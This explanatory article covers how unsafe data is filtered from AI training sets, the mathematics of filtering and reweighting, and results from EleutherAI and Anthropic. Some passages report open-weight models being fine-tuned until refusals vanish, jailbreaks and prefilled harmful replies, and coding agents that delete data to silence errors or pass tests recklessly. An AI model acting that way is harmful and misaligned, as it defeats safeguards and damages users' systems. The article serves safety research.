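# What models lose when unsafe examples are filtered out of training data

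## What unsafe training data is and how it is filtered out

Data filtering means deleting examples from a dataset before a model trains on it. Developers of language models filter out duplicates, spam and garbled text, among other things. For safety, they also remove material such as abusive posts, weapons instructions and records of software doing damage, on the theory that a model is unlikely to reproduce what it wasn't trained on. Researchers disagree about how well this works. Removing threats and nerve agent recipes from the training data may make a model safer, or it may just leave the model without knowledge of what it should avoid, and so worse at recognizing a threat when a user sends one.

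Large language models are trained in two broad stages. In pretraining, which uses most of the data, the model processes trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Post-training then uses far fewer examples to teach the model to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. Developers can filter the data at either stage, but most of the dispute concerns pretraining, where the model gains most of its knowledge and mistakes are hard to undo. Methods for removing knowledge from a trained model often leave some of it behind or damage other abilities, as Chen, Tucker and colleagues note in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), a report on experiments at the AI company Anthropic.

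People who train robots and game-playing programs use a more general vocabulary, which also fits language models. A policy, written π(a | s), is a rule that gives the probability of each action a in each situation s. For a chatbot, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. For a self-driving car, the situation is the sensor readings and the action is a turn of the wheel. A trajectory is a recorded sequence of situations and actions, such as a drive or a software agent's attempt to fix a bug.

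### Three kinds of unsafe data

Toxic text is rude, insulting, threatening or hateful language, such as a forum post that calls another user vermin because of her religion. *Data Management For Training Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives a common definition of it as language likely to make someone leave a discussion. Filters cannot measure that effect, so in practice text counts as toxic when a particular classifier scores it above a particular cutoff.

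Hazardous knowledge means facts and methods that would help someone cause serious harm. A laboratory protocol for making a virus spread more easily is an example, even if it is politely worded. Developers often label the worst of this material CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Records of harmful actions are trajectories in which a person or program does damage, such as the log of a coding agent that deletes a customer's database to make an error message go away. Such a log may contain no insults or secrets.

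Findings about one kind of unsafe data often don't apply to another. The research group EleutherAI got encouraging results from filtering biology papers out of pretraining data, yet *Deep Ignorance*, its 2025 summary of that work, lists as a separate puzzle why filtering seems to work for biological risk but not for toxicity. One plausible reason is that a model can assemble an insult from ordinary words but cannot easily guess the steps of a protocol. Records of an agent's actions differ again, because they matter for the situation the agent was in and what it did next.

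Much of what developers call safety filtering targets pornography, personal information or images of child abuse, which fall outside all three kinds. There are good reasons to remove such material, but readers can learn very little from the phrase "safety filtering" in a model's documentation about whether the developer also removed insults, virology or agent logs.

### How a filter decides

The oldest filters are lists, which developers use to block whole websites or drop any document that contains certain words. *A Comprehensive Survey in LLM(-Agent) Full Stack Safety* (2025) describes one list of 13 million unsafe domains and another of 4.6 million web addresses aimed at spam and adult content. Applying a list takes little computation because the computer only has to look up strings, but this also makes lists crude, because they ignore context. A list that includes the word "breast" will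 match a leaflet on cancer screening.

Classifiers are trained models that give each document a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely it is to be unsafe. The developer picks a threshold and deletes every document that scores above it. What counts as unsafe depends on the examples used to train the classifier. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audits four filters. One is HateBERT, a model further trained on posts from Reddit communities that had been banned for abuse. Another is a list of sexual vocabulary that Google's researchers used to filter C4, a large web corpus. Because these two filters target different content, a document can easily pass one and fail the other.

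Some classifiers grade text by risk instead of labeling it simply safe or unsafe. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) used language models to sort text into five levels of risk, then adjusted its thresholds on 600,000 scored samples to keep informative text. Other developers fix the share of text to delete. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open multilingual model, describes using toxicity classifiers in nine languages to remove the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each. This rule deletes the same share however much of the text is toxic. If only 1% of the Polish documents were toxic, at least four fifths of the deleted Polish documents would be harmless.

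EleutherAI filtered documents using a list of about 6,000 terms and a small classifier. The terms rarely occur outside discussions of the biology in question. Roughly 90% of documents contain fewer than two of them and pass without further checks. The classifier evaluates the rest. The whole process covered more than 400 million documents and added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

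A classifier that does well on a test may still make a poor filter. Chen and colleagues tested six ways of detecting CBRN content on documents that a language model had written. The best was a large model given written instructions about what counts as harmful. It reached an F1 score of 0.96, where 1 would mean that it flagged every harmful document and no others. A much smaller classifier, trained on labeled examples, reached 0.94. The team then filtered real pretraining data and trained new models on what was left. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked, but when the large model was added as a second step, the new model did slightly better on dangerous questions than one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents.

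Most filters delete whole documents, so a long chemistry text can be lost because of one unsafe page. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tested removing individual tokens instead, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. It found that removing tokens reduced the unwanted ability as much as removing documents did, with less harm to the model's other abilities.

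For agents and robots, filtering usually keeps or discards whole trajectories. In filtered behavior cloning, for example, a policy learns to imitate only recorded attempts that pass a test of success or safety. One bad step can therefore remove many good steps from the training data, including any that came after it.

A developer can also keep an example and make it count for less, with deletion as the extreme case. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) mentions that OpenAI cut several biology datasets by a factor of about two when training gpt-oss, its downloadable models of August 2025. Reward-weighted regression, a method from robotics, uses a formula to set how much each example counts.

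### Where to set the threshold

Suppose a corpus has one million documents, of which 10,000 are unsafe. The numbers below are invented, but the pattern is typical of any filter that makes mistakes.

| Threshold | Unsafe documents deleted | Harmless documents deleted | Unsafe share of all deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 6,000 of 10,000 | 4,950 of 990,000 | 55% |
| 0.5 | 9,000 of 10,000 | 49,500 of 990,000 | 15% |

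Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.5 removes 3,000 more unsafe documents, though 1,000 still get through. It also removes 44,550 more harmless documents, about fifteen for each additional unsafe one. The classifier in this example is fairly good, and even at the lower threshold it wrongly flags only one harmless document in twenty. But harmless documents outnumber unsafe ones by 99 to 1, so a small error rate still means deleting many of them.

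The effect of deleting data depends on what the data contains. When EleutherAI filtered with its word list alone, it deleted about 10% of the training data, with little effect on most general tests. The group concluded that deleting too little is a more common problem than deleting too much. As Chen and colleagues filtered more strictly, however, they mainly lost ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the material they wanted to remove.

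They settled on a threshold of 0.939. Filtering at that threshold lowered accuracy on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant drop on their tests of harmless abilities. Blind guessing scores 25% on such a test, so the unfiltered model knew little about the subject to begin with. Filtering still cut its margin over guessing from 8.7 points to 5.8, which is the 33% reduction the team reports.

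### What developers do and what they disclose

Most large developers now report some filtering of pretraining data, but few give details. OpenAI's 2025 *gpt-oss* model card has the clearest statement about hazardous knowledge. It reports that the company filtered out harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", using CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. The *GPT-5* card, from the same year, mentions safety classifiers and names sexual material involving minors as a target.

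OpenAI's documents for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are vaguer. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes data filtering in one sentence about a "data processing pipeline" that, among other things, reduces personal information. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits part of the model's better behavior to changes in "the composition of our pre-training data" but doesn't describe the changes.

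European law has made developers disclose a little more. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides the form. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching (comparing files with fingerprints of known illegal ones) as measures it may use. But OpenAI gave this list in answer to a question about illegal content, and most hazardous knowledge is legal to publish. OpenAI entered "N/A" in the form's optional box for other information about data processing.

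Google's account is about as brief. In its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, Google reports removing pornographic, violent and illegal child abuse material "on a case-by-case basis". Google DeepMind's card for a later model, *Gemini 3.7 Flash*, refers readers to its predecessor's card for information on data processing.

Anthropic published the CBRN experiment described above, including the threshold, as research. But its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 names only "deduplication and classification" among its filtering methods, so it is unclear whether Anthropic was using anything like the experimental filter. Anthropic's 2026 post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a filtered model has one fixed set of abilities. A developer who wanted a second version for a vetted biosecurity laboratory would have to train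 it from scratch.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how Reflection, a developer of open models, filtered the training data for Beam, a model with about 501 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Reflection removed sexual content and personal information from the pretraining data but left filters for individual harms to future models. In post-training, it used a language model to judge sample answers and discard those that complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one.

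EleutherAI complained in 2025 that no provider had described its filtering methods, the amount of data it removed or the measured effect on a model's abilities. *Apertus* and Chen and colleagues have since published some of this information, but the largest companies still don't provide it for the models they release. In Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind *Deep Ignorance*, attributes the silence to competition and fear of copyright suits. As a result, the best evidence on filtering comes from small models built for experiments, such as EleutherAI's, which have 6.9 billion parameters.

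Meta chose not to apply additional filtering to the pretraining data of Llama 2, a family of open models, and *Llama 2* (2023) gives three reasons. An unfiltered model would be more useful for tasks such as classifying hate speech, and it would need fewer examples during later safety training. Heavy filtering also sometimes erases demographic groups by accident. Because the data was not filtered further, Meta warned that nobody should deploy the models without significant safety tuning. The full paper *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, later counted Meta among the developers that had publicly mentioned filtering harmful content.

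### What a model might lose

Meta's reasons cover most of the case against filtering. Its remark about hate speech concerns recognition, a model's ability to tell harmful content or situations from harmless ones. A moderator who had never read a slur would miss some, and a model trained without them may too. Wang and colleagues cite research in which filtering toxic text out of training data made models less likely to produce such text but also worse at identifying it.

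Filtering may also make it harder for later safety training to teach a model to refuse insults or weapons requests, if the model has no concept of what it is refusing. Meta based this claim on earlier studies, and it is among the more contested in the field.

Filtering removes ordinary knowledge when the filter makes mistakes, or when harmful and harmless material are too similar to separate. One example is the chemistry and biology knowledge lost in Chen and colleagues' work. Filters also remove text by and about minorities, because they often mistake a dialect or the name of a group for abuse. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports and tested the filters it found for this effect. Better classifiers would reduce such mistakes, but they would not help where a dangerous skill rests on the same facts as a useful one. Anthropic concedes that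 some skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

Recovery is a model's ability to return to safe behavior after it has entered an unsafe situation or begun an unsafe answer. A driving policy trained only on flawless drives has no examples of how to steer back from halfway onto the verge. Chatbots face a similar problem when an attacker writes the opening of a harmful reply and has the model continue it. Reflection prepared Beam for this by keeping some conversations in which earlier turns had broken its rules. It trained the model only on the last turn, where the assistant refuses to go further.

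## What a model learns from filtered or reweighted examples

Filtering and reweighting change how much each example counts. We can work out the resulting policy with a little mathematics, most of it from robotics and reinforcement learning, in which a policy learns from scores for its behavior. The answers are exact only for an ideal model that fits its training data perfectly. Real models don't, but the ideal case still explains several of the things that go wrong.

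### From imitation to weighted imitation

Behavior cloning trains a policy to imitate every recorded action. Given many recorded pairs of a situation s and an action a, it looks for the policy π that maximizes

sum of log π(a | s)

over all the pairs. The sum is largest when the policy's probabilities match the frequencies in the data. If drivers braked at a certain bend in 30 of 100 recordings, the best policy by this measure brakes there 30% of the time, whether or not braking was wise. Ordinary pretraining is behavior cloning on text. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, write out text versions of this objective and of the others below.

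Filtered behavior cloning puts a weight w in front of each term:

sum of w × log π(a | s)

Filtering gives a weight of 1 to examples that pass the filter and 0 to the rest. Developers of coding agents often use this method and call it rejection sampling fine-tuning. They have a model attempt each task several times, then train on the attempts that pass the task's tests. *FAILFORGE* (Lv, E and colleagues, 2026) used five attempts at each of 2,401 programming tasks. All five attempts failed on 832 tasks, so the hardest tasks, about a third of the total, contributed nothing to training.

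Reward-weighted regression (RWR) uses a sliding scale instead:

w = exp(R/β)

R is the reward, a score for how things went after the action. The temperature β is a positive number that sets how strongly the weight depends on the reward. If a safe drive earns 1, a crash earns 0, and β is 0.5, the crash still counts, but the safe drive counts e² (about 7.4) times as much.

Peters and Schaal (2007) developed RWR in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control* so that robot arms could learn their own motor commands without an exact model of their mechanics. They built on *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1997), which had shown when a related procedure is certain to raise the average reward. In simulation, a three-joint arm learned to trace a figure eight after about two hours of training, using nearly the same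 commands as the mathematically optimal solution. A seven-joint arm took about six hours and matched the optimal solution less closely.

Giving a crash a negative weight instead of a positive one, so that the policy learns to do the opposite, can ruin the model. As the probability of an action approaches zero, log π(a | s) falls without limit, so a negative weight lets the objective rise without limit. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes deleting bad examples as the simple solution, since it puts a ceiling on the objective and keeps training stable. This is a practical reason to filter, whether or not bad examples are informative.

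Advantage-weighted regression (AWR), from Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, changes the weight once more:

w = exp((R − V(s))/β)

V(s) is the average reward that follows situation s, and R − V(s) is the advantage. An outcome now counts as good if it is better than usual for that situation. A driver who comes out of a bad skid with a dented bumper gets a low reward but probably a high advantage.

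Peng and colleagues derive this weight from the more general problem of improving on the recorded behavior as much as possible while keeping the new policy within a fixed distance of it. This limit matters because a fixed dataset gives no information about actions far from those it contains. In the derivation, the temperature β is the penalty for moving away from the recorded behavior. Peng and colleagues also cap the weights, because an exponential can make them enormous. In their tests on standard simulated control tasks, subtracting V(s) gave much better results than RWR.

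### Solving for the new policy

The policy that RWR aims at has a simple formula. Take a single situation s and assume unlimited data. Let π_old(a | s) be the share of recorded cases in which people chose action a, and let W(s, a) be the average of exp(R/β) over those cases. RWR then maximizes

sum over actions of π_old(a | s) × W(s, a) × log π(a | s)

The products π_old(a | s) × W(s, a) are positive but don't add up to 1. Call their total Z(s). Dividing each product by Z(s) turns them into a probability distribution q, and dividing everything by the same constant doesn't move the maximum. The problem is now to maximize the sum of q(a) × log π(a | s). By a standard result, Gibbs' inequality, this sum is largest when π equals q. Therefore

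π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) × W(s, a) / Z(s)

The new probability of an action is its old probability times the average exponentiated reward that followed it, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2021) proves the same result for a version that uses the reward itself as the weight instead of its exponential.

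The formula multiplies each action's probability under the old policy by a weight, so an action that nobody took keeps a probability of zero, however good it would have been. Reweighting can only shift probability among recorded actions.

Cloning and filtering turn out to be the two ends of the same scale. When β is very large, R/β is close to zero and every weight is close to 1. At β = 100, a safe drive counts only 1.01 times as much as a crash, and the new policy is almost exactly the old one. When β is very small, the reward dominates. At β = 0.1 a safe drive counts about 22,000 times as much as a crash, which is deletion for most purposes. With rewards of 0 and 1, the formula then becomes

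π_filtered(a | s) = π_old(a | s) × P(success | s, a) / P(success | s)

The exception is a situation where every recorded attempt failed. All the weights are then equal, so in the ideal case RWR imitates what people did there, while filtering removes every example of that situation.

### An example with 100 drives

Suppose a company has recordings of 100 drives over an icy hill road (the numbers here are made up). In 60 of them, the driver was careful and arrived safely. In the other 40, the driver went fast. Twenty of the fast drivers were lucky and didn't skid, and the other 20 skidded. Ten of those who skidded countersteered (turned the wheel in the direction of the skid), and five of them recovered while five crashed. The other ten braked, and all of them crashed.

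The company trains a policy on these recordings and deploys it on the same road, where half of all fast drives skid. The policy chooses a speed and, in a skid, whether to countersteer or brake. We assume it reproduces its training data exactly.

| Training method | Drives fast | Countersteers in a skid | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning all drives | 40% | 50% | 15% |
| RWR with β = 0.5 | 31% | 81% | about 9% |
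| Deleting crashed drives | 29% | 100% | about 7% |
| Deleting drives with a skid | 25% | no data | 6% to 12.5% |

Cloning produces a policy that crashes as often as the drivers did. It goes fast in 40% of drives, skids in half of those, and crashes in three quarters of the skids, so it crashes in 15% of all drives.

Deleting the 15 crashed drives leaves 85, of which 25 are fast, so the policy drives fast 29% of the time. It always countersteers in a skid, because the only skids left are the five in which countersteering worked. Half of its fast drives skid and countersteering fails in half of those, which means the policy crashes in about 7% of its drives.

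Deleting every drive with a skid leaves 80 drives, 20 of them fast, so a policy trained on them drives fast 25% of the time. Half of its fast drives still skid on the real road, so it skids in 12.5% of all its drives, though its training data contains no skids. It crashes in about 6% of drives if it happens to countersteer in every skid, and in 12.5% if it brakes in every skid.

RWR gives each safe drive a weight of 7.39 and each crash a weight of 1. The weights of the careful drives add up to 443, and those of the fast drives add up to 25 × 7.39 + 15, or about 200, which is 31% of the total weight. In a skid, countersteering has a weight of 5 × 7.39 + 5, or about 42, and braking has a weight of 10, so the policy countersteers 81% of the time. It crashes in about 9% of all drives.

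In every row, the policy still drives fast on an icy road at least a quarter of the time. In the full recordings, all 60 careful drives arrived and 15 of the 40 fast ones crashed. That is enough to conclude that the policy should never drive fast, but none of these methods extracts that lesson from the data.

Deleting the crashes makes this information harder to find. All 25 fast drives that remain after filtering arrived safely, so fast driving looks perfectly safe in the filtered data. Filtering by outcome keeps reckless acts in proportion to how often they turn out well. A coding agent that wipes a folder without checking its contents will usually do no harm. If the tests then pass, a filter such as the one in rejection sampling fine-tuning will keep the attempt as an example of good work, because the tests check the final code and not how the agent produced it.

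Deleting every skid does more to discourage speed, and in the best case it gives the lowest crash rate in the table. But it also removes all five recoveries along with the crashes. The policy's behavior in a skid then depends on how it generalizes from ordinary driving, where the natural way to slow down is to brake. Whether deletion is a good choice depends on how far the policy can avoid skids through its own actions. If careful drivers also skidded now and then, say on hidden ice, the missing recoveries would matter much more. In text, a forum thread in which one user makes threats and another calms things down also records a recovery. A filter that deletes whole documents for containing threats removes the calming reply too.

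Filtering also removes the evidence for why some actions should be avoided. After the company deletes the crashed drives, the data contains no drivers braking in a skid, but it also contains no drivers jumping out of the car. A policy trained on this data can't distinguish an action that ended in a crash ten times from one that nobody tried. This makes no difference on this road, because the policy countersteers anyway, but it could matter on a new road where braking looks like the obvious response.

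RWR keeps the crashes in its training data but does slightly worse here than the outcome filter, because it still brakes in 19% of skids. Any positive weight trains the model to imitate an example, if only slightly. Keeping bad examples therefore teaches a model to avoid them only if the training method marks them as bad in a way the model can use.

AWR's effect is less obvious, because V(s) is the same for every action in a given situation and so cancels out of the formula for the ideal policy. With β = 0.5, AWR gives the same numbers as RWR. But real networks can't fit every situation equally well, and the weights determine where they make their errors. Štrupl and colleagues note that weighting by reward, as RWR does, puts more weight on situations that people visit often and that tend to end well. On the hill road, RWR gives the average example of a skid only 40% as much weight as the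 average example of choosing a speed, because most skids end in a crash. With AWR the figure is 134%. Down-weighting by reward gives too little weight to dangerous situations as a whole, including what people did right in them, and subtracting the average, V(s), corrects for this.

### The problem of lucky outcomes

The survival of the lucky fast drives is an example of a known flaw in methods that imitate whatever preceded a good result. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the flaw with a gambling game. The recorded player picks at random among three actions. One always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 in half of the rounds but loses 2.5 on average. Imitating only the rounds that paid exactly 1 produces a policy that takes that gamble a third of the time and loses about 0.17 per round on average, when it could have earned 1 every round.

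More data doesn't help, because the lucky rounds make up the same share of the winning rounds however many rounds are collected. Paster and colleagues attribute this problem to the missing failures. Once a filter has removed the losing bets, gamblers always win in the remaining data, and no policy can reproduce those results in the real world.

They also tested this on a simplified version of the sliding-tile puzzle 2048, in which chance plays a large part. A policy trained to predict the moves that go with a given final score won about 60% of its games when given a winning score as its target. The result was the same whether it trained on 5% of the data or on all five million recorded moves. Their own method sorts games into groups so that a game's group doesn't depend on how its chance events turned out, then labels each game with its group's average score instead of its own. A policy trained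 this way could win about 80% of the time.

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, worked out how much luck such methods can stand. Let ε be the chance that a step has an unpredictable result, α the share of the data that reaches the desired reward, and H the number of steps. The policy then falls short of the reward it is asked for by at most

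ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

If chance plays no part in the outcome, ε is zero and so is the shortfall. Otherwise, the bound on the shortfall grows with the square of the number of steps, and quickly when good outcomes are rare, because a rare good outcome is more likely to be due to luck.

One of their examples shows how people's habits in the data can keep a model from learning to prefer the better action. Suppose one action succeeds 90% of the time but people chose it in only 10% of cases, while the other succeeds 10% of the time and people chose it in the remaining 90%. Each action then accounts for half of the successes. A policy that imitates the successes chooses each action half the time and succeeds half the time, even though the data is enough to show which action is better.

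A low score for a whole trajectory can also hide good steps within it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues simulated a point moving around a plane, gaining reward in a small goal area and losing it in a larger ring around the goal. The recorded movements were random walks. Most walks that reached the goal had spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so their total reward was negative. Policies conditioned on a high reward never achieved a positive one. Methods that estimate the value of each step separately can, in principle, combine good parts of different trajectories, but Brandfonbrener and colleagues found that these methods were often unstable in practice.

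RWR adds its own bias toward gambling, because it averages the exponentials of the rewards rather than the rewards themselves. With β = 0.5, an action that always earns 1 has a weight of 7.4. An action that earns 0 or 1.8 with equal odds averages only 0.9, but its weight is about 18.8. Štrupl and colleagues disprove Peters and Schaal's claim that a suitable transformation of the reward would leave the best policy unchanged. When the rewards are only 0 and 1, as on the hill road, the exponential can't reverse the order of two actions in this way, but the riskier action still keeps some probability.

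The effect of luck eventually disappears if the company can repeat the process. Štrupl and colleagues prove that reward weighting without the exponential eventually reaches the best policy, provided that each round uses new data from the latest policy and that the policy can represent any rule. On the hill road, where outcome filtering amounts to the same thing, the share of fast drives would fall from 40% to 29% after one round, then to 24% and 19% after the next two. This is slow, and every round causes some real crashes. A developer filtering a fixed collection of web pages can run only the first round.

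How much luck matters depends on the kind of unsafe data. A toxicity classifier scores the text itself, so a toxic document passes only if the classifier makes a mistake. The same is true of filters for hazardous knowledge. Luck becomes a serious problem with records of actions, where the label depends on how events turned out. Conversations fall somewhere in between. If a developer labels a whole chat harmless because nothing bad came of it, the chat may have ended well partly because the user ignored a dangerous answer.

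### Why tagging has the same ideal solution

Conditional training keeps all the data and gives the model a tag with each example that marks it as good or bad. When the model is used, the developer sets the tag to good. *RvS* (2021) places many such methods in one framework, where the tag can also be a numerical reward or a goal to reach. Because the model trains on crashes tagged as bad, one might expect it to make better decisions than a model that never saw a crash.

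In the ideal case it does not. A perfectly fitted model that receives the tag "good" chooses each action as often as it occurs among the good examples. By Bayes' rule, that is

P(a | s, good) = P(a | s) × P(good | s, a) / P(good | s)

If "good" means that the drive succeeded, the formula is the same as for outcome filtering. On the hill road, 85 drives are tagged good and 25 of those are fast, so the tagged model drives fast 29% of the time. It always countersteers, and it crashes in about 7% of drives. Brandfonbrener and colleagues derive the same expression for numerical rewards, and *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise describes the result as a reweighted version of the recorded behavior. Luck causes the same problem as in outcome filtering; the 2048 policy that won only 60% of its games was a conditional policy.

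If conditional training beats filtering with the same labels, as it often did in Korbak and colleagues' tests on text, the reason must be some difference between real models and ideal ones. One possible reason is that a real network uses many of the same internal features whichever tag it receives, so what it learns about ice from the crashes may improve its driving under the good tag.

Conditional training also uses more data. Brandfonbrener and colleagues compared it with cloning only the best-scoring fraction of trajectories. If that fraction is 10%, conditional training learns from ten times as many examples. They expect it to win when the low-scoring examples still contain useful information about how the world works. But the model has to learn bad behavior as well as good, which may take a larger network. Deleting 1% of a huge web corpus still leaves plenty of data, so this argument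 is weaker for pretraining than for robots, unless the deleted 1% contains most of the corpus's material on some subject.

The company Physical Intelligence chose tags for its robots for this reason. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, object that weighted regression discards or heavily discounts much of the data, which makes it "a kind of filtered imitation". They also give a formula for going further than the good tag alone. It compares the model's predictions with and without the tag, and exaggerates the difference:

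π(a | s) × (π(a | s, good) / π(a | s))^k

The developer rescales the results to add up to 1. With k = 1, this is ordinary conditional training. With k = 2, the policy on the hill road would drive fast 21% of the time instead of 29%, and crash in about 5% of drives. A model trained only on the filtered drives can't do this by itself, since it has nothing to compare its predictions with.

The largest gains probably come from finer labels. Korbak and colleagues found that tags worked substantially better on individual sentences or lines of code than on whole documents. Amin and colleagues tag individual robot actions. They train a second model to predict, at any moment in a task, how well the rest will go, and tag an action as good if the prediction rises enough after it.

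On the hill road, choosing to drive fast lowers the chance of arriving safely from 85% at the start to 62.5%. Ideal labels of this type would mark that choice as bad in all 40 fast drives, including the 20 lucky ones. In a skid, countersteering raises the chance of arriving safely from 25% to 50%, so the labels would mark it as good in all ten cases, including the five that ended in a crash. A policy asked for good actions would never choose to drive fast, and would countersteer if it skidded anyway.

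Filtering could use these labels just as well. The company could delete the decision to drive fast and keep the countersteering from the same drive, and the ideal policy would be identical. *ALIGN* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about robot data that mixes errors with recoveries, where a filter that works on single frames of a recording can keep the recoveries too. But someone needs the crashed drives to work out the labels, because without them fast driving looks safe. Even if the policy never trains on unsafe data, the person or system that labels its training data has to learn from unsafe examples.

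Such labels are hard to get right. In a task where a robot stacked bowls, 98% of the frames marked as good by the best labeling model that Wang and colleagues tested were good, but the model found only 79% of the good frames. A filter would discard the other 21%, while conditional training would keep them under the wrong tag. In conditional training, the tag may also have little effect on the policy. Wang and colleagues saw this when the robot's policy received the tag only as words in its instructions, and they got better results by feeding the tag directly into the part of the network that produces movements.

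## The case for removing unsafe data

A model trained on tagged or reweighted data still learns what the bad examples contain. This may not matter much for recordings of careless driving, but if the examples are instructions for growing a pathogen, someone may extract them with a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safety training). Chen and colleagues give this risk as a reason to filter out harmful data instead of using conditional training, where the model learns from tagged examples.

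Developers can teach a model to refuse unsafe requests during post-training, and many also run classifiers that check what users ask and what the model answers. Neither safeguard is much use once a developer releases an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download. Whoever downloads it can leave out the classifiers and fine-tune the model (train it further on examples they choose) until it stops refusing.

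Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI trained a version of it with rewards for complying with unsafe prompts (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and with some tuning it kept its scores on ordinary science questions. On one set of long-form questions about biological threats, the released version scored zero because it refused to answer. After further training on biology and web browsing, the model scored above the human experts.

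People who favor filtering argue that dangerous knowledge should never get into the model. According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb is unlikely to be much help to someone who wants to make one, even if it never refuses. This works only if the model doesn't pick up the knowledge from the rest of its training data and it is hard for anyone to put the knowledge back later, and researchers have tested both conditions.

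### How much EleutherAI's models failed to learn

*Deep Ignorance* is the most thorough public test of filtering. The team trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion were general web text, and the last 50 billion, the "annealing" phase, contained more science and more questions with answers. The models had the same design and amount of training, so differences in what they learned should come from the filtering.

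The target was knowledge measured by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test. Its questions are a proxy for dangerous knowledge. They cover biology someone would need before working on a weapon, but the answers aren't dangerous in themselves. One question is which viral vectors (viruses used to carry genes into cells) work in both dividing and non-dividing cells.

EleutherAI compared two ways of using its word list and classifier. The strong filter used only the word list and deleted every document it flagged, removing 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents. The weak filter did the same in pretraining, but in the annealing phase the classifier checked the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless, so only 4.96% were removed. On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the word list caught 98% of the documents with the target knowledge,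 but only 44% of the documents it flagged contained any.

A model can score 46% on WMDP-Bio just by always picking the longest answer, so the team removed questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also ran a version with 1,076 questions in which the model is shown one answer at a time, and the answer it gives the highest probability counts as its choice. Blind guessing scores about 25% on either version.

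| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biothreat proxy, options shown together | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Biothreat proxy, answers rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU (school and university subjects) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| PIQA (everyday physical common sense) | 76.4% | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| LAMBADA (guessing a passage's last word) | 47.1% | 47.3% | 54.1% |
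| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 55.8% | 55.9% | 55.8% |

When the models rated each answer separately, the strongly filtered model did no better than guessing. When they saw the options together, both filtered models scored 9 or 10 points above chance. Some of that margin may come from test-taking skill, since removing the questions that three particular models could guess won't remove every clue to the right answer.

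The general scores barely changed, except on LAMBADA, where the weak filter's model gained seven points. There is no obvious reason why removing virology would make a model better at predicting the last word of a story. The documents that replaced the deleted ones may have helped, or scores may vary this much between training runs by chance. If they do, the strong filter's 1.7-point loss on MMLU could also be chance.

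### Comparison with Anthropic's result

Chen and colleagues found a smaller effect. Accuracy fell by 2.9 points, which is 33% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing, the reduction described earlier. The drop is only about 9% of the model's original accuracy, but that figure is less informative because a model with no knowledge would still score 25%. The drop is unlikely to be noise, since the reported error on each accuracy is 0.4 points.

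By the same measure, EleutherAI's weak filter removed 50% of the advantage when the options were shown together and 84% when answers were rated separately. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's filter had to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biology. Chen and colleagues also kept their two datasets the same size by drawing the filtered one from a larger pool, so the filtered model wasn't worse just because it was trained on less data.

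The unfiltered models in both studies had fairly little knowledge of the dangerous subjects. It is therefore unclear whether filtering would still work on a larger model, which could learn more from whatever the filter missed.

### What happens as models grow

Rathi and Radford tried to remove models' knowledge of medicine without losing their knowledge of biology, a closely related field. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages.

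Rathi and Radford trained one set of models on data from which a classifier had deleted medical documents. For the others, the classifier marked individual medical tokens, which were handled by either loss masking or token removal. In loss masking, the model still reads the medical tokens but isn't trained to predict them. In token removal, a placeholder also replaces the tokens, so the model never reads them.

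They then measured each model's loss on medical articles, which is a score for how badly it predicts the text. To make losses easier to interpret, they converted them into a compute slowdown:

slowdown = computation spent on the filtered model / computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30-fold with document removal and more than 7,000-fold with token removal. After token removal, a model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computation.

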